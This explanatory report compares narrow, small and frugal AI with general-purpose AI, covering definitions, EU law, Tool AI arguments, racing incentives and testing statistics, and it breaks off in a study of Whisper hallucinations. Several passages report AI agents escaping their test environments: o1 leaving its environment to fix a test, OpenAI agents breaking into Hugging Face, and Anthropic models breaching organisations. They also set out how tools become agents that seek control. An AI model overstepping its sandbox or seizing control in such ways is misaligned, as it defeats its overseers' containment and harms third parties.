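# Narrow and small AI models as a safer alternative to general-purpose AI

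## What do narrow, small and frugal mean?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one defined task, such as spotting faulty parts on a production line. General-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, uses one model to write, translate, program and answer questions on almost anything. Some researchers, engineers and governments argue that narrow AI is safer for many jobs because its makers can state in advance what it should do and check whether it does it. Critics question the extent of this advantage.

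People discussing this idea tend to mix up three properties. An AI system is narrow if its task is limited. It is small if its model runs on modest hardware. It is frugal if its designers used no more data, computing power and energy than the task needs. These properties often occur together, but a system can have any one without the others, so evidence that narrow systems are easy to test, for example, doesn't show that small ones are.

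### Models, parameters and tests

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. One of the simplest models is a straight line, y = wx + b, that predicts the price y of a flat from its floor area x. The numbers w and b are the model's parameters, and training sets them. A computer starts from arbitrary values, compares the line's predictions with the prices of flats already sold, changes w and b a little so that the error shrinks, and repeats until it stops shrinking.

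Modern models have millions or billions of parameters, but the principle is the same. Most are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes as layers of connected nodes. The parameters include the strengths of these connections, called weights, which training adjusts. In a network for images, the early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Nobody programs these features by hand, which is one reason developers understand so little of what happens inside the largest models.

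A model with enough parameters can memorize its training examples, so a good score on those examples is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and later score the model on this held-out test set. If a fault detector labels 960 of 1,000 held-out photographs correctly, its measured accuracy is 96%. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also distinguishes "training data" from "testing data", which is used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on sale.

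That 96% applies only to photographs like the ones in the test set. If the factory changes its lamps or starts making the part from a shinier metal, the inputs will differ from those on which the developers tested the model, and its accuracy may fall without anyone noticing. This difference is called distribution shift, and narrow models are as exposed to it as any other kind. It is part of a wider problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose system will be in the world.

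A model is also different from the product built on it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the network), while a system consists of the model plus everything around it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. GPT-4 was a model, and the ChatGPT app was a system built on it. This distinction is not fully settled. In academic papers and regulatory documents, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of which define the model only as part of a system.

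In one of their cases, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI, the developer, restored the service by adding disclosures, which changed the system, but the data may still have affected the model's parameters. The difference between system and model also matters for narrowness, because a company can put a restrictive interface around a model that remains capable of much else.

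### One task or many

Developers train nearly all narrow models by supervised learning. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph of a component with the label "faulty" or "sound", and training adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the defining feature of task-specific AI, which developers build to perform an intended task that the training data can express. A narrow or task-specific model is therefore one that developers trained to turn one defined kind of input into one defined kind of output.

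General-purpose models are first trained on unlabelled data. In this self-supervised training, the computer creates exercises from the data, for instance by hiding a word in a sentence and adjusting the model's parameters until it fills the gap correctly. The hidden word is the right answer, so nobody has to label the text, and it can run to trillions of words. Filling gaps is useful mainly because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it leaves the model with an internal representation of how words relate, which developers can use for tasks they never trained it on. This breadth also makes the model hard to evaluate, since no single set of right answers covers everything it might do.

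The EU's legal definition is similar. Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. It mentions self-supervision on large amounts of data as typical but does not require it. On its *General-purpose AI models* page, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, more plainly describes a general-purpose model as one trained without a specific task defined beforehand, and gives a production-line fault detector as an example of a specialised model.

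### Scope, size and autonomy

A small model is one that runs on a laptop, a phone or a single chip. For language models, this means up to roughly ten billion parameters, a conventional limit that changes as hardware improves. Frontier models, at the other end of the scale, are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and their developers mostly keep the number of parameters secret.

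A model small enough to fit comfortably on a phone can still be general-purpose under EU law. The European Commission needed a quick way to tell which models are general-purpose, and it partly used size as a stand-in for scope. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of computing is typical for a model of only one billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

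The amount of computing used in training doesn't track a model's size closely either. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission checked its threshold against eight reference models. "Model A" is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so Model A took about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²², just under the threshold. "Model H" has only 1 billion parameters, but its training took 6.5 × 10²³ operations, well over it. Model A is larger but falls below the threshold because its developers trained it for less time.

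*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that AI agents call on, defines autonomy as the ability to fulfil tasks without external direction, such as follow-up prompts from a person, and adds that it depends on how someone has configured the system. This makes autonomy, unlike size, a property of the system rather than the model. The same language model can answer one question at a time in a chat window or work through a long series of actions from a single instruction.

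The table sets five systems side by side.

| System | Range of tasks | Size of model | Autonomy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector for medical scans | One: scan in, suspected tumours out | Small | Low: a doctor reads the result |
| AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure predictor | One, at a very high level: protein sequence in, three-dimensional shape out | Small enough for a single chip | Low: a scientist runs it and uses the output |
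| Self-driving car | One activity, driving | Limited by the computers in the car | High |
| "Model A", a 3.8-billion-parameter language model | Many | Small: about 7.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a laptop can hold | Low in a chat window |
| Claude Code, a programming agent from the company Anthropic | Many | Large; exact size not public | High if the user configures it so |

The self-driving car is the clearest example of a narrow AI system that is also autonomous and dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves such cars out of its scope because they are narrow systems, yet few AI products act with less human direction or can kill people more directly. Narrow systems can also be highly capable. AlphaFold 2 has a single task, at which it does what no chatbot or unaided biologist can. The Tool AI proposal would keep AI under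 human control by withholding at least one of high autonomy, generality and capability, so it depends on systems being able to have some of these properties without the others.

Researchers who study agents also keep them apart. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a dimension that runs from agents specialised in one task to agents that can shift between domains. As summarised in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), the scheme has three other dimensions, which are autonomy, efficacy (the ability to act directly on the surroundings) and the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to a simple division between narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, they propose five levels instead, from an agent that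 masters a single game but cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related one, to an agent that covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. Using levels seems right for the car, because driving involves seeing, predicting what other people will do, and steering, which makes it a good deal broader than labelling scans even if both count as one task.

Narrow scope does not by itself make a system harmless. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) assesses only general-purpose AI, but it lists biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations among the harms narrow AI can cause.

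### Borderline cases

Models in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, are the hardest to classify as narrow or general-purpose. *Defining AI Agents* describes a well-known scheme that gives protein-structure prediction as an example of a narrow capability. But the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, as general-purpose because a system can perform a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within one domain. The 2026 edition keeps it on the list, along with the biological model Evo 2, because researchers can adapt such models to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing cyclic peptides (small ring-shaped protein fragments).

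Adaptability is a loose test, because engineers can retrain almost any neural network for a neighbouring task with a modest amount of new data. Wang and colleagues accept that this is true of task-specific models, but reply that developers seldom do it because rebuilding the model is simpler. Applied strictly, the test in the 2026 report would also classify AlphaFold 2 as general-purpose, since some of the adaptations the report lists start from models trained only to predict protein structure. A structure predictor does not meet the Commission's quick criterion, because it outputs the coordinates of atoms rather than language, images or video. However, the Commission allows that a model outside the criterion may still be general-purpose if it is general enough.

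Conversely, some models pass the computing threshold, but the Commission does not count them as general-purpose because they do too few things well. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists models for transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds models that reconstruct missing parts of an image, and a model that generates songs but needs the user to supply the lyrics. A speech transcriber that passes the threshold is narrow but takes a lot of computing to train.

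Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on examples of a particular task, is harder to classify and matters more in practice. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general language model to sort radiology reports into urgent and routine. Wang and colleagues hold that the result is still a general-purpose model, even though it now performs a prediction task, because fine-tuning modifies a working model, which continues to rely on the broad internal representation from its first training. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 adopts the same rule. The EU's approach to responsibility is at least consistent with it. The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a general-purpose model only when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, far more than the hospital would use.

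The two texts classify the finished system differently. Under the 2025 report's definition, any system based on a general-purpose model is a general-purpose system. Article 3 of the EU Act also requires that the system be able to serve a variety of purposes, so the hospital's sorter would fall outside its definition if the interface accepts only radiology reports and returns only one of two labels. Both descriptions are accurate, because the hospital has a narrow system with a general model inside it, and the model's other abilities may remain in its parameters. For questions of safety, reserving "narrow" for models trained on one task from the start loses less information. Fine-tuning could in principle remove all of a model's other abilities, and the definitions handle that case badly.

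### Frugal AI

Frugal AI is a way of designing AI systems in which the designers first specify what the system has to do and ask whether the job needs AI at all. If it does, they build a system that meets that requirement, with a verified margin, using as little data, computing, energy and money as they can. Countries and standards bodies word the definition differently; this version follows *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026).

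"Frugal" describes a process that can lead to quite different products. A requirement to sort radiology reports will probably lead to a small task-specific model, or to a list of keywords and no AI. If the requirement is to answer questions about any public service in a dozen languages, the sufficient option that uses the fewest resources may well be a compressed general-purpose language model, which would be frugal without being narrow. A developer can also build a narrow model wastefully, with ten times the computing that its task needs.

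Frugality does not guarantee safety, because the requirement a frugal model is built to meet may leave out something important. A frugal model that screens applications for benefits may hit its accuracy target and still concentrate its errors on one group of applicants if the target doesn't include fairness. Ravindran and colleagues think that smaller and better-scoped systems are often easier to interpret and govern, but they acknowledge that this is not automatic and that a system can be "efficient yet unjust". They therefore propose frugal AI as one part of a wider programme of responsible AI, which separately requires human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

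## Who says narrow AI is safer, and who disagrees?

People who call narrow AI safer may mean any of four things:

- Engineers can test a narrow system like any other product, because they know what it should do.
- It lacks the range of abilities that many kinds of misuse require.
- It lacks the range of abilities it would need to escape human control.
- It costs less to build, so more organisations can have their own and power over AI is less concentrated.

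These four claims are independent. The claim about testing could be true even if no AI ever escapes human control, and the claim about control could be true of systems that only a rich company can afford. Hardly anyone holds all four with equal conviction, and some advocates of narrow AI think other advocates have misunderstood what makes AI dangerous.

### Tools with a known job

The claim about testing comes mainly from critics of the AI industry, such as Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google fired her in 2020. In *Frugal AI*, an interview for a series by the AI Now Institute and two partners, Gebru (2026) compares speech recognition with ChatGPT. A speech recognition system takes a recording and should output the words spoken, so a developer can check the output against the recording. ChatGPT takes any kind of input and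 can produce any kind of output, and Gebru thinks such a system is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task". She sees nothing new in building for a defined task, since nobody designs a single vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land and by sea.

Gebru's example of what goes wrong is Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing and translating speech, which doctors have used for patient notes. In one case, a speaker said they thought a man was wearing a necklace, and Whisper transcribed this as the man holding a "terror knife" and killing people. Gebru blames the habit of using one giant model for everything, since older speech recognition systems made mistakes but did not invent whole passages.

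Whisper is not a very good example for Gebru's argument. It turns speech into text and does little else, so it is narrow by most definitions. Having a defined task evidently doesn't stop a model from making things up. It does make the made-up text easy to catch, because anyone with the recording can hear that the transcript is wrong, but Gebru points out that users who don't save the recording lose this check.

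Gebru had made a related argument in 2024 with the philosopher Émile Torres. In their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal of the field. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. According to Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers normally test a product under "standard operating conditions", but a product advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no such conditions, so a tester cannot tell which failures matter.

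Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one way this happens "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that someone will have to make later, when they will be harder to make. A hospital might buy a chatbot "for clinical use" without deciding whether it will summarise notes or suggest doses, and so without setting an acceptable error rate for either. Researchers do the same when they praise a model as general without saying in what sense. The paper lists eight meanings of the word, including the variety of tasks a model can do, the variety of data it accepts, and whether it can handle tasks that were not in its training.

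This position paper is about what researchers should aim for and does not measure how safe narrow and general systems are, so it supports narrow AI only indirectly. If developers must state a specific goal before anyone can judge a system, they will find this easier for a system with one goal.

The claim about testing has an advantage over the claim about control because it doesn't depend on a forecast about future AI. But a system can pass every test and still cause harm by working as intended. Gebru, who works in computer vision, counts face recognition and gait recognition (identifying people by their walk) among the bad things in her field, even though both have clear inputs and right answers.

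### Tool AI and the fear of losing control

The claim about control grew out of a proposal for general AI. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about AI that would act on its own towards the wrong goals. According to *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky agreed that such an agent would be dangerous but thought that nobody needed to build one. His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car.

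Karnofsky's idea of Tool AI was much broader than a narrow tool like Google Maps. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes him as saying that a "tool-AGI" was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". This system could advise on any subject but would leave all the acting to people. Tool AI in its original sense was therefore general rather than narrow, and a narrow system such as a self-driving car can still act autonomously.

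Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied a month later that tools would be hard to specify and make safe in some of the same ways as agents, and that few leading thinkers on AGI were proposing them. General tools do have this problem. Travel time covers most of what a driver wants from a route, and the driver can spot a mistake on the map. But no single number covers what someone wants from a plan to end malaria, and they may be unable to foresee what the plan would do, in which case having to approve it gives them little control.

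Later writers moved the idea closer to narrow AI. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which very advanced abilities come from many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. He did not think this removed the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later post, in which the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, argued for tools and for a ban on what he called executive AI.

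The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives the fullest recent version of the argument that narrow AI is safer in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He wants governments to cap computing power to stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. Developers who did combine them would also be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that they would pay even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from strict liability.

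*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes AI systems in terms of autonomy, generality and capability. Aguirre regards systems with only one of these properties as the least problematic. An auction bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but need much more careful management. AI tools can still do harm, but Aguirre likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

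An AI might need all three of Aguirre's properties (autonomy, generality and capability) to escape human control. It would have to keep going without instructions and work around whatever people did to stop it, which could involve security software, money and persuasion. AlphaGo plays Go better than anyone alive, but it can only output moves on a board. The argument is strong for systems this narrow and weaker for moderately general ones, because nobody has a measure of how much generality is too much. Aguirre also wants engineers to combine AI components and ordinary software into systems that are highly general and capable as a whole. These would have two of his three properties, and his confidence in them depends on people being able to follow what passes between the parts.

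Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses "Tool AI" more loosely. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) defines it as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples are the AI behind a Nobel Prize in 2024, self-driving cars, and the military AI of the time. The term has therefore meant a general adviser that never acts, a system that lacks at least one of three properties, and any AI under human control. Narrow models clearly fit the second definition. They fit the first only if a person carries out the action, and the third only if people can control them.

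### Misuse, cost and power

Narrowness prevents some misuse. A model trained only to find tumours in scans can't write a fraudulent email or explain how to make a poison. Aguirre's main worry about misuse is that AI could replace a team of experts. A rich person could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but skilled chemists who would agree are hard to find. A capable and obedient AI would remove this obstacle for many people.

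However, he lists this among the dangers of powerful Tool AI, so he doesn't think that avoiding AGI removes it. He wants strict limits on which models developers may release to the public, because users who have a copy of a model can remove its safeguards. Narrowness would not help against a model whose one task is dangerous, such as designing toxic molecules. Of the four claims, this one has the least committed defenders, and their position is closer to saying that narrow systems leave fewer kinds of misuse to guard against.

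The argument about cost and power comes mostly from Gebru. She works with small organisations that build language technology for their own communities, including Te Hiku Media for Māori, Lesan for Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP for Ghanaian ones. They curate their own data and use small models. Gebru proposes that they form a federation to share data and offer customers a single interface, so that someone who needs both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages would not have to deal with each organisation separately.

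She also says DAIR calculated that a computing cluster with a one-time cost of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. The cluster would pay for itself in about ten weeks, leaving aside running costs. But this saving comes from owning the hardware instead of renting it, and a company training a chatbot might save in the same way. Narrow models are relevant because they need little enough computing for a cluster of that size to be worth having.

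Aguirre also fears concentrated power but expects less from small producers. He doubts that freely available models would spread power much, since three companies still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He prefers public development of AI, payment for people whose data trains it, and public shareholdings in the large companies. His caps on computing power would depend on the few companies that control the supply of specialised chips. A $400,000 cluster would presumably fall far below any cap, so his plan and Gebru's could coexist. However, his relies on central control much more than hers does.

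### One remedy, several dangers

These writers favor narrow AI for different reasons. Tegmark thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Gebru speaks of people who want to build a "machine god" and then claim to be building one. She describes harms that are happening now: unreliable tools, stolen data, exploited workers and environmental damage.

The disagreement is also political. Gebru and Torres hold a group of futurist movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, partly responsible for the pursuit of AGI. They call these movements TESCREAL, an acronym. Tegmark and Aguirre both helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI. DAIR's TESCREAL reading list includes an article about a $665 million gift to the institute, under a heading that calls the gift a "TESCREAL donation".

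| Who | Main danger | Claims they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (in 2012) | A general AI that acts on its own | Control, by withholding autonomy |
| Tegmark | An international race to build AGI that nobody can control | Control; testing, through numerical safety standards |
| Aguirre | Loss of control and concentration of power | Control; misuse, in part |
| Gebru | Unreliable tools, exploitation and monopoly | Testing; cost and power |
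| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Vague goals, and hype that passes for science | Testing |

Aguirre and Gebru's agreement does not extend to small general-purpose chatbots. Aguirre considers them one of the least worrying kinds of AI because they are neither autonomous nor very capable. Gebru says she is not in favour of building ChatGPT with fewer resources and asks why anyone needs chatbots at all. She objects that a chatbot's task is undefined, which remains true when the model is smaller.

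Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, only partly supports the case for narrow AI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that "you can't really align them", meaning make them reliably do what people intend. That is a reason to avoid depending on them, but Marcus still expects great things from AGI built by other means. He also told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Progress since then makes this hard to believe, but his complaint about alignment doesn't depend on it.

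### Do tools turn into agents?

The best-known objection to Tool AI is that it will lose to AI that acts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The argument is partly economic, since a system that needs a person to approve every step can go no faster than that person. Gwern also argues that agents should think better, because they can run an experiment or look for more data when they are unsure, while a tool has to work with what it is given.

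In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they own. The best plan may then be to put the AI in charge. The tool could recommend this without being designed to seek control, just by searching for the best plan.

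Companies have largely behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies make their systems act more independently because customers want it. It also says that training AIs to be effective tends to make them act this way anyway, and gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which once got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

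But these arguments mostly count against withholding autonomy as a safety measure, rather than against limiting a model's task. Armstrong's argument works only if the tool can propose putting the AI in charge, and a route planner can only propose routes. Gwern's argument does apply to narrow models, since a scanner that could order a second image when the first was unclear might well find more tumours. But that scanner would be a narrow agent whose only new action is ordering scans, and its hospital could cap their number. A developer can therefore allow a narrow model some autonomy and keep most of the protection that comes from its limited task. Karnofsky's general adviser lacks that protection, so its safety depends entirely on its lack of autonomy.

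In 2026 several general-purpose agents left their test environments. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident, and OpenAI published its own account in August, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

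These incidents support Aguirre's warning about combining the three properties. They also suggest that a limit built into a model is more dependable than a barrier around it. OpenAI relied on isolation, which failed, whereas a tumour detector needs no isolation because it can only produce a marked scan. The incidents are weaker evidence that breadth itself is dangerous, because the agents were taking a hacking test, and an autonomous model trained only for hacking might have done the same.

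### Harm in human hands, and competition

A tool that never acts by itself can still do a great deal of damage if its user means harm. Aguirre accepts this and describes several ways it could happen besides weapons, including large-scale fraud by systems that impersonate people and entertainment generated to keep a particular person hooked. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society can manage such tools. He argues that more powerful systems would hardly make these problems easier, unless people simply put them in charge and hoped for the best. This is a reasonable comparison with AGI, but it doesn't show that a powerful tool is safe.

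Competition is another difficulty, because each company and country may fear that a rival will build something stronger, even if everyone would be better off with tools. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined. Tegmark calls this a suicide race. If nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least gets ahead of its rival.

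A simple calculation shows where the two views differ. Suppose a government values winning the race with a controllable AGI at W and losing control of it at −L, both relative to a world in which everyone keeps to tools, and estimates its chance of keeping control at p. If its rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only when pW is greater than (1 − p)L. If L is nine times W, p must be above 90%. Racing can therefore be rational for someone who thinks control is likely and defeat by a dictatorship would be dreadful, but not for someone with Tegmark's estimate of p.

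The calculation changes if the rival is already racing, because the catastrophe may then happen whether or not this government joins. Holding back gives up the chance of winning and may reduce the danger only a little. Tegmark would answer that a race makes both sides cut corners, which lowers p, the probability of control, for everyone. Even so, restraint is stable only if each side believes that control is unlikely and that the other side believes this too.

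Tegmark thinks national self-interest will be enough to make countries adopt AI safety standards. Countries adopted standards for medicines and aircraft for their own good and harmonised them afterwards, and he expects the United States and China to do the same for AI and then press other countries to follow. But while a country that bans an unsafe medicine protects its own patients whatever its neighbours allow, a country that bans uncontrollable AGI is still exposed if someone builds it elsewhere, so it needs its rivals' cooperation from the beginning.

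Competition also affects ordinary narrow products. When Meta announced a model that it said could translate between 200 languages, including 55 African ones, some potential investors told the small organisations Gebru works with to close, and potential customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. Neither group based its response on which system translated Amharic better. Breadth attracts money and customers by itself, so a specialised company may fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

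### What would the world give up?

If general AI could cure diseases that narrow AI can't, avoiding it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. *Keep the Future Human* argues that this loss would be small, because some of the most capable systems, such as those for science, games and image recognition, are already fairly narrow, and scientists with good tools don't need to be replaced. It also argues that waiting is reversible, unlike a catastrophe, because humanity can build AGI later, once it is safe, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

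About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die in the couple of decades that Tegmark is willing to wait. AGI would not have saved most of them, but Aguirre admits that slower progress in medicine is a real drawback. The argument for waiting still works if the chance of a permanent disaster is substantial. A reader who thinks that chance is tiny will think the delay does too much harm, so this objection depends on the same estimate of p as the argument over the race.

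### Does a guarantee of control settle it?

Tegmark answers several of these objections by defining Tool AI as controllable. A system that nobody can show to be controllable therefore isn't Tool AI, and he argues that regulators should not allow its release. The developer would have to prove controllability with numbers, just as makers of other dangerous products have to prove safety. According to *The Hopium Wars*, regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% (one in a million) per hour, and a reactor's meltdown risk to be below the same percentage per year. Aguirre also asks for a number, along with a justification for it.

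Tegmark calls AI systems tools only if they can be controlled. The label doesn't make a system controllable, so applying it to existing AI assumes what needs to be proved. He also applies his own test loosely. He counts the military AI of 2024 as Tool AI because military leaders don't want to lose control of it, but their preference doesn't show how often control fails.

It is much better as a rule for regulators. It puts the burden of proof on developers, and it partly answers Gwern, because developers who turned a tool into an agent would need new approval. It handles misuse conventionally, with tighter rules for more harmful products, much as governments regulate fentanyl more strictly than hammers. It does not address competition, since the rule works only where a government is willing to enforce it.

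The rule also favours narrow systems. The maker of a tumour detector can say which scans it accepts, measure its error rate on scans with known answers, and explain why the error rate should be similar at the next hospital. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of the chance that a general-purpose agent will evade control. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide such guarantees, but he says that today it works for quite short programs and simple properties. Risk may be hard to estimate even for a narrow system. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, still can't list everything that might appear on a road.

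## Why is a task-specific model easier to test?

A tumour detector is easier to test than a chatbot mainly because its developers decided what it should do before they built it. Wang and colleagues find that this gives tests of task-specific models three advantages. The target is obvious, since the developers trained the model towards a stated goal and can measure how often it meets that goal. The scope is limited, because the developers know what kind of input the model will receive and what people will use the output for. Other people can reproduce the tests, since anyone with the same inputs, right answers and scoring method should get the same result.

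For a narrow model, the held-out test set measures performance on exactly the task the model learned. A general-purpose language model learned to predict words, but its users want it to do other things. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and hope that a good score predicts performance on real tasks that require the same ability. Wang and colleagues consider this link weak because the test questions seldom resemble the work people give these models.

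It is also unclear what a test of a general-purpose model should cover. The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, and a mistake means something different in each case (unsuitable content, an invented court ruling, a security hole). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a large model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the answer depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and with which checks, none of which a developer can observe by testing the model in isolation.

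Small choices in how a model is tested can make results harder to reproduce. Two evaluators who test a model on summarising medical notes may get different results because they worded the request differently. Both results can be correct, but a hospital that uses a third wording cannot tell from either how well the model will do there.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on n test inputs, which the tester drew independently and at random from the inputs it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

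p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean tests therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean tests, which a group of hospitals could manage, although someone has to label all the scans correctly. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4,740 tests in total to support the same bound.

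Now suppose that a general-purpose model performs 1,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on each task, taken separately, is at most 0.1%, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure. Some of those bounds could still be wrong. If all 1,000 tasks had true failure rates just above 0.1%, about 50 of them would pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 bounds at once, the tester would need 9,899 tests without a failure per task, or almost ten million in total.

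The developer could save a lot of work by testing the model on 2,995 requests drawn at random from everything users ask, the same number of tests as for the tumour detector. If the model handled them all correctly, its average failure rate across all uses would probably be below 0.1%, but the rate could be much higher for someone who uses it for only one task. If each of the 1,000 tasks accounts for a thousandth of requests, a model that always fails at one task and never at the others has an overall failure rate of 0.1%.

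The figure of three million is also based on treating the tasks as unrelated. A model that translates French well probably translates Spanish well too, so fewer could be enough. How many fewer depends on how well success at one task predicts success at another, and Wang and colleagues consider that link weak.

Testing has limits for narrow systems as well. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writes that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around one per 100 million hours, and considers this impossible to achieve with today's AI components. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a thousand machines running day and night. Engineers who want such guarantees need other evidence, such as mathematical proof.

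### Inputs that nobody tested

The calculation assumes that there is no distribution shift, and it gives no warning when there is. Suppose a hospital tests a detector on scans from its own machines, and the detector fails on 0.1% of such scans. A tenth of the scans it later receives come from a make of scanner that was absent from the tests, and on these it fails 20% of the time. The true failure rate is then

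0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 2.09%

or about 21 times what the hospital expects. Another 10,000 tests on scans from the old machines would make the hospital more confident in the 0.1% without bringing it any closer to the truth.

The mistake is easy to find once someone thinks of the other scanner, because 14 scans from it would give the hospital a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A narrow task makes it easier to think of such tests. An engineer and a radiologist can list the makes of scanner, the ages of patients and the kinds of implant that the detector will encounter, but nobody could write such a list for a model that answers any question. The list for a narrow model can still miss something simple, as happened in speech recognition.

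### Sentences that nobody said

Gebru chose speech recognition as an example of a well-defined task, and it seems ideal for testing. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substitutes, inserts or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. But the error rate did not reveal that OpenAI's Whisper invented text; a study of the invented text did.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested the Whisper service on 13,140 segments of speech, averaging about ten seconds each. The segments came from interviews with 437 English speakers in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran each segment through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023, with the default settings. A program then picked out the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words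 and Whisper had produced more words than the speaker said. People checked these segments by hand.

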